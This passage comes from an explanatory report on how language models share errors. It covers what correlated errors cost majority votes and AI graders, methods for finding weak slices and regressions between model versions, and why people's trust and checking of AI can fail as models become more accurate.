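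Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for tempting wrong answers in another way. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. Pairs gave the same wrong answer more often than this baseline predicted. The researchers also measured how alike two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saved when it compressed their texts together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.09 for the least alike. The baseline doesn't account for some questions being harder overall, so difficulty could explain part of the excess.

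These three results show that models of similar origin or type share errors, but not that stronger models share more of them. The evidence for a link to capability still comes mainly from the two 2025 studies, whose measures treat all questions as equally hard.

A small comparison of newer models is inconclusive. In *FinGREAT* (2026), a test in which models classify financial passages, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each got 35 of 483 passages wrong, including 27 that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared two or three. Only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models in the test, so at least 25 of the 27 were classified correctly by some other model. But two weaker models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma4-12B, overlapped almost as much. By the published counts, their error consistency was 0.68, compared with 0.75 for the stronger pair, though they made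 more than twice as many errors. With so few passages, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Bauer's economic model doesn't settle the question either. It assumes, without proof, that the common share of error rises with capability. Bauer bases this assumption on Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, so the objection about difficulty applies here too. The model's starting value for the common share, 0.60, is the HELM agreement rate. Chance alone would produce a rate of 0.33, and correcting for chance, as error consistency does, would lower the starting value to 0.40. Bauer describes the 0.60 as an order of magnitude and accepts that the model's predictions about future AI would fail if the common share did not rise.

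### What shared errors cost a vote

When several models vote on an answer, the vote will be wrong if most of them make the same error, whether the cause is a hard question or similar training. Adding a different kind of model can help if the errors come from similar training, but not if the question is hard for every model.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If n votes are equally variable and every pair of them has an error correlation of ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

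n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The table shows this effective number of voters.

| Error correlation | 3 voters | 10 voters | 40 voters | Limit as voters are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 40 | No limit |
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The limit is 1 ÷ ρ, so at a correlation of 0.68, even a very large group of voters is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The last two rows use correlations from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), which tested small models on questions based on common misconceptions. The 0.68 correlation is between copies of the same model, where voting amounts to repeated sampling. Models from four different families correlated at only 0.40, so ten voters from different families would be equivalent to about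 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues also had copies of one model trade in a simulated betting market. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40, while a copy working alone scored 70%.

Averaging numerical estimates from different models can fail when the models share errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, combining 15 models barely reduced the persistent part of their error, which would have fallen by a factor of 3.9 if the models had been independent.

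*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The vote scored 0.843, below the 0.905 of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models averaged 0.746, and 15 models of that accuracy with independent errors would reach a correct majority about 98% of the time. Shared errors therefore lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 points. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best.

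At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. With four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer on 98.7%, so the figure doesn't by itself support Manrique and colleagues' interpretation that the group "knows" answers that a vote can't recover.

The study also reports that models cluster by capability rather than company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, groups with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of with Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, the clusters are based on how often models choose the same option, and the study does not correct for the agreement that accuracy alone produces.

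A few of the shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Of the ten hardest questions, two were about a document the models didn't have, and one included the answer option "thirty percent (10%)".

### Shared errors in grading and hiring

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when one model grades others by comparing their answers with its own. The grader gives credit for wrong answers it shares and withholds credit for right answers it missed, so

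graded accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions both get wrong with the same answer − share that only the graded model gets right

Suppose a grader is right on 80% of four-option questions and a weaker, unrelated model is right on 60%. The weaker model should then score about 9 points too low. In practice, every grader scored models weaker than itself too high, most of all those from its own company or family, and scored stronger models too low. Question difficulty can contribute to the weaker models' high scores, because if the same questions are hard for both, a weaker model will rarely be right where the grader is wrong.

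In a simulated job market, up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% (0.75²⁰) expected if the rankings had been random and unrelated. This shows that the models agree, but not whether they are wrong about the people they reject, because firms that judged every applicant perfectly would also all interview the same quarter and reject the other 75%.

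A second simulation therefore compared firms' hires with human ratings of the applicants, with each firm filling one job. Among the markets that used models, firms were least likely to hire the best-rated applicants when they all used the same model. They were most likely to do so when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though these models agree with one another more than randomly chosen ones do. In that market, the newer models' greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety for employers.

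## How to find a pattern in the remaining errors

Researchers found most of the patterns described so far because they already suspected where to look. Someone about to replace an old model with a new one may have several suspicions, one or none, and there is a method for each case.

### Comparing groups named in advance

If test items carry labels, such as a topic, a language or a patient's age, anyone can compare the error rates with and without each label, using the difference, the ratio or another measure of concentration. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, did this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They asked it 160 questions that each required finding a code in a document full of linked tables, and it got 58 wrong. Its error rate was 65% on questions with a long chain of lookups and 7.5% on the rest. In several of the errors, it gave the result of an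 earlier lookup instead of following the chain to the end.

A gap between groups doesn't show that the group label causes the gap. Repantis and colleagues confirmed higher error rates for questions with any of five properties, but four of these were combinations that included the long chain, so all five pointed to the same weakness. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* that in chest X-rays, apparent differences between men and women often come from medical equipment visible in the picture.

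The method also can't find groups that nobody recorded. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on patients' race or ethnicity, and fewer than 1% came with information on their income or social position.

### Changing one detail

Two groups of real cases usually differ in many ways. A *paired-input test* avoids this by giving a model two versions of the same input that differ in a single detail. If that detail shouldn't matter but the answers differ, at least one answer is wrong, so the test can reveal errors without an answer key. Economists have tested employers this way by sending them matching résumés under different names. Li and colleagues' car-wash questions also come in pairs, but in those the changed detail should change the answer.

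*Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) applied the test to teams of AI models that rate how urgently patients need care, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers took 120 real emergency cases and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Each team was five copies of one model, which answered separately and then read some of one another's answers over two rounds of debate. A final step combined their answers into a decision. The researchers tested five model families and four arrangements of who could read whose answers, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

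In 57 of the 60 runs, the teams gave the Black versions more urgent care than the White versions on average, and in the other three there was no difference. The average gap was small, at 0.02 to 0.07 levels depending on the combination, or a net shift of one level in about two to eight of the 120 cases. Because every run used the same cases, a few cases where all the models treat the two versions differently could account for the whole result. The shift is therefore consistent on these cases, but the 57 runs are not independent confirmations of it. The study also doesn't compare stronger models with weaker ones.

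A model's answers vary between runs, so some pairs will differ even if race has no effect. The direction of the differences helps to separate random variation from an effect of race. When the models answered alone, they gave the Black and White versions different urgency levels in 574 of 7,200 comparisons. They rated the Black version more urgent in 462 of these and the White version more urgent in 112. Random variation should produce differences in each direction equally often, so it could explain about 112 in each direction but not the other 350.

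A comparison of accuracy between groups would have missed this pattern. In cases where the hospital had recorded a level, each model's average distance from that level differed by at most 0.034 levels between the Black and White versions. The models tended to underrate urgency, so a shift towards urgent care brought some answers closer to the record, and four of the five models were slightly more accurate on the Black versions. Reading the models' explanations wouldn't have helped either. Wang and colleagues asked two of the models to explain their decisions, and none of the 1,983 explanations for differing decisions mentioned race.

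A paired test measures only the effect of the detail that someone chose to change. This one changed a stated label, so it can't show how the teams would respond to a name or a dialect.

### Searching for groups that nobody named

*Slice discovery* programs search for sets of similar inputs on which a model often fails. A well-known one is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Domino*. Their example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so the model can learn to look for the drain and then miss the patients whom nobody has treated yet. If the records don't mention drains, no comparison of labelled groups will reveal the problem. Domino looks for it as follows:

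1. **Embed the inputs.** A separate model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. It also does this for phrases, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it end up close together.
2. **Fit the clusters.** The program groups the pictures using the embedding, the true label and the prediction of the model under test. One cluster might hold X-rays without drains that show a collapsed lung and that the model called healthy.
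3. **Describe each cluster.** The program averages the embeddings in the cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, which leaves what is distinctive about the cluster. It then picks the closest of several thousand phrases.
4. **Confirm on new data.** The program sorts pictures it has not used before into the same clusters, and the tester checks whether the error rate is still high.

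In the second step, the weight that cluster *j* gets for a picture is proportional to

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(true label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

The number γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the picture's appearance. Suppose the model called a picture of a collapsed lung healthy, and the picture looks equally typical of two clusters of the same size. In both clusters, 80% of the pictures show a collapsed lung, but the model calls 80% of the first cluster healthy and only 20% of the second. With γ at 1, the weights are 0.8 × 0.8 and 0.8 × 0.2, so 80% of the picture's membership goes to the first cluster. With γ at 2, that share rises to 94%. A high γ gathers errors of the same type, at the risk of mixing pictures that have little else in common.

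Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice. It found 36% of these slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, its first-choice phrase described the slice correctly 35% to 41% of the time, depending on why the model was failing. When the cause was a spurious correlation, simply sorting photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clusters. The researchers warn that such a tool can give a false sense of security, which is reasonable given that Domino missed nearly two thirds of the known slices.

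Later methods produce purer clusters. *CB-SLICE* works with models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as the size of a bird, and then use them to work out the answer. It clusters the errors by which concepts the model got wrong. On a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, 70% of the pictures in CB-SLICE's best-matching clusters belonged to the known weak slices, compared with 17% for Domino. The gap was much smaller among the ten most typical pictures in each cluster, at 78% for CB-SLICE and 72% for Domino. CB-SLICE also takes its explanations from the model under test, whereas Domino's come from an outside model that makes errors of its own. For one group of misclassified women, Domino's explanation included the word "man".

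CB-SLICE needs labels for all the relevant concepts and a model of this type, so it can't be applied directly to a commercial chatbot. It also clusters only errors. A kind of picture can make up many of the errors because it is common, so the tester still has to calculate the error rate among all pictures of that kind.

Other recent methods use language models to suggest what might be going wrong. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes ways object detection might fail, and a second model looks for those failures in particular regions of the pictures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) searches for recurring failures of language models beyond the questions in a fixed benchmark.

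*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models pass and fail them. The results of some models can then help predict another model's failures. The method gave a failed task a higher risk than a passed one 88% of the time. Difficulty alone could explain much of this, because if 17 models fail a task, the eighteenth probably will too.

### Do discovered groups reveal more than recorded ones?

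Bissoto and colleagues tried a simplified version of Domino on a model that detects enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They fitted 15 clusters to about 22,000 X-rays and measured the model's accuracy in each cluster on another 22,000. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded information such as age, race and other illnesses. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that 11 of the 15 clusters and 8 of the 17 recorded groups differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining X-rays.

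The range is wider partly because the clusters depend on the model's own predictions. The group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of X-rays that the model classified as positive. Overall, the model detected 47% of enlarged hearts, correctly classified 94% of the other X-rays as negative and had an accuracy of 87%. Those figures imply that only about 58% of its positive predictions were right, so a large group of them would have an accuracy near 60% even if the X-rays had nothing else in common. A fairer test would compare each group to a random set of X-rays with the same mix of positive and negative predictions.

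Some of the groups were informative anyway. When the researchers looked through the group with the second-lowest accuracy, they noticed many pacemakers. They retrained the model to do better on that group, and its accuracy on X-rays with pacemakers, averaged over patients with and without enlarged hearts, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test X-rays had labels for pacemakers, so the gain could be due to chance, but the group gave the researchers an idea they could test. Other groups had no clear description. Two that looked similar in the records differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts the model detected.

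### Sorting errors by their cause

ErrorMap, the method Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used to sort thousands of failures into 17 types, groups a model's mistakes, whereas slice discovery groups the inputs that the model gets wrong. A language model reads each question that the evaluated model got wrong, along with the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. It lists the steps that a correct answer needs, checks which of them the evaluated model got right, and gives the first major mistake a short label, such as "wrong unit conversion".

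A language model then reads the labels in batches and proposes categories, which it revises as it reads more. Once the categories are final, the model assigns each error to one. It can repeat the process within a category to find narrower types of error.

The result can show what an upgrade improved. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher than the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash on one set of benchmarks, and ErrorMap showed that Pro made far fewer calculation and incomplete-reasoning errors. The method can also show that a benchmark measures something other than its stated subject. On three benchmarks known for difficult reasoning, about 44% of errors were more technical, such as miscounting or leaving out a required part of the answer.

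Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report that the categories covered 95.2% of the errors. To check the assignments, they showed another language model each sampled error with its assigned category and a random alternative, and the model chose the assigned category 92% of the time. This is a weak check, because guessing would score 50% and a random alternative is often easy to rule out.

ErrorMap analyzes only failures, so it can't give the error rate for a type of question. If a third of a model's errors are miscalculations, the model may be bad at arithmetic, or the benchmark may contain a lot of arithmetic. To find out, someone has to write new questions that need arithmetic and count how many the model gets wrong, as Vendrow and colleagues did for the two patterns they found.

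### False alarms from searching many slices

Suppose a model makes errors at random on 4% of items, and each slice has 100 items. The average slice will have four errors, but some will have many more by luck.

| Errors in the slice | Chance for one slice | Expected number among 500 slices |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more | 4.8% | 24 |
| 10 or more | 0.7% | 3.4 |
| 12 or more | 0.07% | 0.3 |
| 14 or more | 0.005% | 0.02 |
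| 15 or more | 0.001% (1 in 90,000) | 0.005 |

Ten errors in a slice that someone chose beforehand would be good evidence of a weakness there. But in a search through 500 slices, three or four will have that many by chance. Fifteen errors are convincing even in a slice found by searching, since a search of this size would produce one by chance only about once in 180 attempts.

The *Bonferroni correction*, which Bissoto and colleagues used, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. Keeping the risk at 5% over 500 slices means flagging a slice only if chance alone would produce that many errors or more at most 0.01% of the time, which here requires at least 14 errors. The correction allows few false alarms but misses many real weaknesses.

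The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the share of reported slices that are false alarms. If 12 of the 500 slices have 11 or more errors, and chance would produce about one such slice, roughly 9% of the 12 are probably false alarms. Someone who accepts 10% false alarms would report all 12, while the Bonferroni correction would keep only those with 14 or more errors.

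Neither correction is enough if a program built the slices by looking at the errors. There are then far more possible slices than the program reports, and a cluster made to contain errors will have a high error rate by construction. The solution is to measure the slice again on data not used in the search. Of the 3.4 slices expected to reach ten errors by luck, only about 0.16 would be expected to have eight or more errors in another 100 items, while a slice with a true error rate of 10% would do so 79% of the time.

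Repantis and colleagues give an example of a pattern that nearly vanished on new data. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 115 questions about texts. Using about half of the questions, they tested whether each of 34 properties of the questions and texts was related to the model's errors. The error rate was 36 percentage points lower for texts that mentioned many names and other specific things. If this had been the only test, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but correcting for all 34 tests raised that probability to 28%. On the other half of the questions, the gap was 5 points.

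Their own method, JANUS, shuffles each label among the items to estimate how large a gap chance can produce, as Qi and colleagues did with gender in their voting study. In simulations based on the same 115 questions, with no real patterns to find, JANUS still reported a pattern 8.5% of the time. The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, with the same check on new data, did so only 1.4% of the time, so it is the safer choice here.

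### Why the search gets harder as models improve

A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to compare. Suppose a tester has 100 items from a slice with three times the average error rate.

| Aggregate error | Errors expected in an average slice | Errors expected in the weak slice | Chance that an average slice has as many | Items needed to expect 12 errors in the weak slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
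| 4% | 4 | 12 | 1 in 1,500 | 100 |
| 2% | 2 | 6 | 1 in 65 | 200 |
| 1% | 1 | 3 | 1 in 13 | 400 |

The weakness is the same relative size in all three rows, but at a 1% error rate it is hard to distinguish from chance. A model that makes a quarter as many errors needs a test set about four times as large to give similar evidence. Many tests are too small even for weaker models. Repantis and colleagues simulated tests of 115 to 160 questions with a real difference of 15 percentage points built in, and their method confirmed the difference less than 10% of the time. The confirmation rate reached 80% only when the difference was at least 36 points.

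Running each question more often also uncovers errors, but it can take many runs. A model that fails a question once in 100 runs will still pass it five times in a row 95% of the time. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3n on 5,694 requests that might draw an unsafe reply. The rate of unsafe replies was 0.63% whether they ran each request 5 times or 150 times, but the number of requests that produced at least one unsafe reply rose from 84 to 290.

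They also tested whether results from the short test could show where to look for more failures. They trained a program to recognize features of requests that went with unsafe replies, and used it to rank the requests that had passed all five runs. The tenth ranked riskiest contained 18.7% of the failures that the long test later revealed for Gemma and 25.4% for another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random. For Qwen, a simple ranking by similarity to requests that had already failed did almost as well. The automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of replies, so some of these rare failures may be grading errors.

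Choosing tests based on earlier results helps most when there are few tests. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) tested an airline assistant on 70 scenarios. With 50 tests, methods that used earlier results to choose each test achieved 66% to 86% of the best possible result, compared with about 24% for spreading tests evenly or at random. With 700 tests, the advantage almost disappeared.

Targeted tests exaggerate how common errors are. Wu, Xue and colleagues, for example, selected their impossible requests because a strong model had failed them. Targeted tests can also miss new weaknesses. Anyone who uses them should therefore keep a random sample of ordinary questions as well.

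### Comparing an old and a new model slice by slice

A new version of a model can get questions wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls each such case a *negative flip* and compares older and newer versions of several open models. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, for example, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, while Qwen3 said the howler monkey. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved between 121 and 296, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. Retesting only the questions on which the old model was least confident would miss some of the flips.

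Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, point out that a single flip says little about a system as a whole, while an overall score doesn't show which abilities got worse. They describe an approach in between, which rejects an update if any slice falls below a threshold, such as the old version's score. Taken literally, that rule would reject almost everything. If nothing has really changed, each slice is about as likely to go down as up, so at least one of ten slices will almost certainly go down. The following procedure uses the same idea but allows for chance:

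1. **Choose the slices before running the new model.** Include the topics and groups of people that matter most, the old model's known weak spots, and paired inputs for details that shouldn't affect the answer. Decide how large a decline would be unacceptable.
2. **Collect enough questions.** Suppose an upgrade makes 5% of a slice's answers newly wrong and 1% newly right. About 300 questions give an 80% chance of detecting the change if this is the only slice. With a Bonferroni correction for ten slices, it takes about 500.
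3. **Run both models on the same questions**, with the same instructions and the same grading. Repeat the old model's run too. If a model gets a question right 80% of the time, two runs of that same model will produce a negative flip on it 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2).
4. **Read the negative flips.** Remove questions with a faulty answer key, and correct any grading errors. Apply the same checks to answers that became right, or the comparison will favour the new model.
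5. **Test each slice.** Check whether the answers that became wrong outnumber those that became right by more than chance would explain, and correct for the number of slices.
6. **Search for slices that nobody named.** Run slice discovery or ErrorMap on half of the data, and check whatever it finds on the other half or on new questions.

*RAGFlip* (2026) shows a useful way to report the results of the fifth step. It examines what happens when a newer program replaces an older one in finding passages that help a language model answer questions. The newer program lost the relevant passages for 74 of the 4,875 questions (1.5%) where the older one had ranked a relevant passage first, and for 27 of the 354 (7.6%, with an uncertainty interval of 5.3% to 10.9%) where it had ranked a relevant passage between sixth and tenth. Most of the 143 losses across all groups were in the first group, despite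 its lower rate. Few of the losses mattered in the end, because the language model's answer had already been wrong with the old passages in 119 of the 143 cases.

In an invented example, a company tests a new customer service assistant on 5,000 questions divided into ten slices. The table shows the total and two of the slices.

| | Questions | Newly wrong | Newly right | Change in error rate | Chance of a split this uneven if nothing changed |
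|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 5,000 | 60 | 140 | −1.6 points | Less than 1 in a million |
| Refunds | 400 | 18 | 4 | +3.5 points | 0.4% |
| Questions in Polish | 200 | 9 | 3 | +3.0 points | 15% |

The new assistant is clearly better overall but worse on refunds, where the result passes the corrected threshold of 0.5% (5% ÷ 10). The result for Polish doesn't pass, but with only 200 questions, the change in the error rate could be anything from a slight drop to a rise of about 6 points. The company needs to test more questions in Polish before it can rule out a serious decline.

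## How far to trust a stronger model whose errors are patterned

A company that finds a weakness like the one on refunds still has to decide whether to use the new model, and how closely people should check its answers. There is a general argument for caution:

1. People set their trust in a model by its overall accuracy.
2. They check its answers less as that accuracy rises.
3. The errors that remain gather in slices where the overall accuracy does not apply.
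4. People who work in those slices will therefore trust the model too much exactly where it fails.

Suppose people catch 90% of the old model's 2,000 errors but only 60% of model B's 500, because model B is much better on average. In both cases, 200 errors get through, but the number that get through in the weak spot rises from 20 to 120.

### Trust in the average

People seem to base their trust on overall accuracy. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which a model's stated accuracy and its observed accuracy both substantially affected people's trust, while the confidence score on each prediction had very little effect. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the initial reliability of an automated aid affected people's trust in it, but their trust did not follow later changes.

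Doctors can miss even a drastic drop in an AI's accuracy. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI that classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that it had scored 96% in validation, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then on 60%, 50% and finally none. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Half of them classified each recording alone before seeing the AI's answer, and their unaided accuracy did not fall, so the recordings had not become harder.

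Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when asked about changes. A weakness limited to one kind of question would presumably be harder to notice, because most of the AI's answers would still be right. But the experiment tested an AI that got worse, and people may treat an improving one differently.

Other studies find too little trust. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own information. One of the researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave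 a statement a 95% chance of being true. People this sceptical are safer where the stronger model tends to err, but they lose some of its benefit everywhere else.

### Less checking as accuracy rises

*Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, from the HBS AI Institute, summarises a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some had an AI that they knew was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time. Recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. The 75% group spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more. The experiment dates from 2022 and covers a single task, so it shows that a better AI can lead to worse decisions, but not how often.

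Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things, which happens less often with a more accurate model.

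Even checkers who keep trying miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that adding checkers may not help, because people who all see few errors can develop the same tendency to miss them.

Paying people to stay alert also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit if their pay depends only on the accuracy of the final answers. Suppose a check takes $1 of effort and always catches an error. A worker who skips it still earns the bonus for a correct final answer whenever the AI is right, so the bonus must be at least $5 if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, $20 at 5% and $100 at 1%.

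Sometimes it makes sense to check less. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed AI drafts containing company figures. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups caught every planted error, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error (27 ÷ 600). The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher. Applying one average rate to every draft is risky. At an average of 4%, the rule would be to check nothing, even if a small group of drafts had an error rate of 30%.

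### Overconfidence where the model fails

Whether a stronger model's errors concentrate on certain kinds of input depends on the upgrade. The large version of Whisper did worse than the medium one on Indian accents, while the larger Qwen3-ASR narrowed the gaps between groups. Where errors concentrate, someone can know a model's average accuracy and still overestimate the model on those inputs. Model B, for example, is right 95% of the time overall but only 70% of the time in its weak spot.

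*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models the consequences mathematically for workers who divide limited effort among projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a larger AI always improves the joint result. If they overestimate it, they can cut their effort so much that, over some range, a larger AI makes the joint result worse. If they underestimate it, the joint result improves with the AI's size, but more slowly. The theory shows that a larger AI can make the result worse, but it doesn't establish that this is common.

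Experiments confirm that people often accept wrong answers from AI. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* cites research from the Wharton business school in which people accepted incorrect AI answers 80% of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right. On the questions it got wrong, accuracy changed by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The help did not make people measurably worse on those questions, but it did little to help them catch the AI's errors.

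The argument for caution is therefore plausible, and there is good evidence that people can check too little. But the support for it comes from separate studies, none of which followed people through a real upgrade to see whether they stopped checking the kinds of cases that the new model handles worse than the old one.

### Why a known pattern is easier to guard against

Concentrated errors can be an advantage if people know the pattern. Suppose a team can check 1,000 of the 10,000 answers and corrects every error it finds. The table shows how many errors remain.

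| Answers the team checks | Old model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000 at random | 1,800 | 450 | 450 |
| The 1,000 in the weak spot | 1,800 | 350 | 200 |
| 1,000 outside the weak spot | 1,800 | 461 | 478 |

It doesn't matter which of the old model's answers the team checks, but checking B's weak spot removes 300 errors, six times as many as checking B's answers at random. To remove that many with random checks, the team would have to check 6,000 answers. But the benefit depends on knowing the pattern, and a team that checks the wrong group of answers does slightly worse than one that picks at random.

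Based on the figures in *Counting the Bandages*, checking all of B's answers would take 4,500 hours and save 5,000 by preventing errors, a net gain of 500 hours. Checking only the weak spot would take 450 hours and save 3,000, a net gain of 2,550.

A known pattern has other advantages. Developers may be able to remove many errors by fixing one cause, and users can avoid the model for the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong. Checkers who see only answers from the weak spot will find an error in about three out of ten, so the prevalence effect should be weaker. If B's 500 errors were scattered, choosing which answers to check would work no better than picking them at random.

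*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) offers some support for sending people the kinds of cases a model handles poorly. When a language model did social science research, human oversight improved reliability most on a historical dataset that was probably the least familiar to the model. The comparison covers only a few datasets and includes no direct measure of familiarity.

Targeted checks work better alongside ordinary ones. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions would reach their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 would if they added ordinary review. If it flagged all of those errors, the figures would rise only to 21 and 27, because it cannot detect some types of error.

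### Can people learn the pattern by themselves?

The idea that people work better with an AI whose errors are easy to describe goes back to Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or pass up the reward and get the right answer from a computer. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, a player who always accepts earns nothing on average, while one who knows exactly when Marvin fails averages 3.2 cents per object.

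Marvin's errors followed rules such as "fails on small circles". Players earned more with one such rule than with two, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. They also learned more easily when Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the rule. When it failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the others, players' choices hardly improved with practice.

Model B's pattern is much less clear than that. It fails on 30% of questions in the weak spot and 2.2% elsewhere, so someone who asks 100 typical questions will see about three errors in the weak spot and two outside it. The game had artificial rules and only about 19 players per version after the researchers removed the lowest scorers. Still, its results suggest that people would struggle to discover B's weak spot from experience and that someone should tell them about it.

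*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes to do that by showing users how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In three experiments set in a medical context, Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that even general warnings made people less likely to take on an AI's bias. Over 50 trials with feedback in *Learning to Trust* (2026), many participants got better at judging what an AI's confidence meant, though some did not. But *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors, so much of the evidence on which patterns people can learn still comes from the 2019 game.

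### When an update moves the errors

A more accurate update can hurt a team by failing where people had learned to trust the old version, as Bansal, Nushi and colleagues found in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Halfway through 150 rounds of the same game, they replaced Marvin, which was right 80% of the time, with a version that was right 85% of the time. Players did better when the update only removed errors. When it also introduced errors on objects that the old version got right, they did worse than players who got no update.

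This can happen because of how the payments work. A player who has learned the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 of every 100 answers and earns $3.20. In the worst case, all 15 of the new version's errors are among those 80, so a player who doesn't adjust accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents. The loss shrinks as players learn the new pattern.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They trained simple programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger training set improved every program, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised compatibility, at first with little loss of performance.

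Compatibility is also an average, so a high overall score can hide a low score on one group of questions. In the invented example, the old model gets 8,000 answers right, including 800 in the weak spot, where B gets 700 right. If B introduces only 100 new errors, all in the weak spot, its compatibility is 0.99 overall but 0.88 there.

### Failures on easy questions

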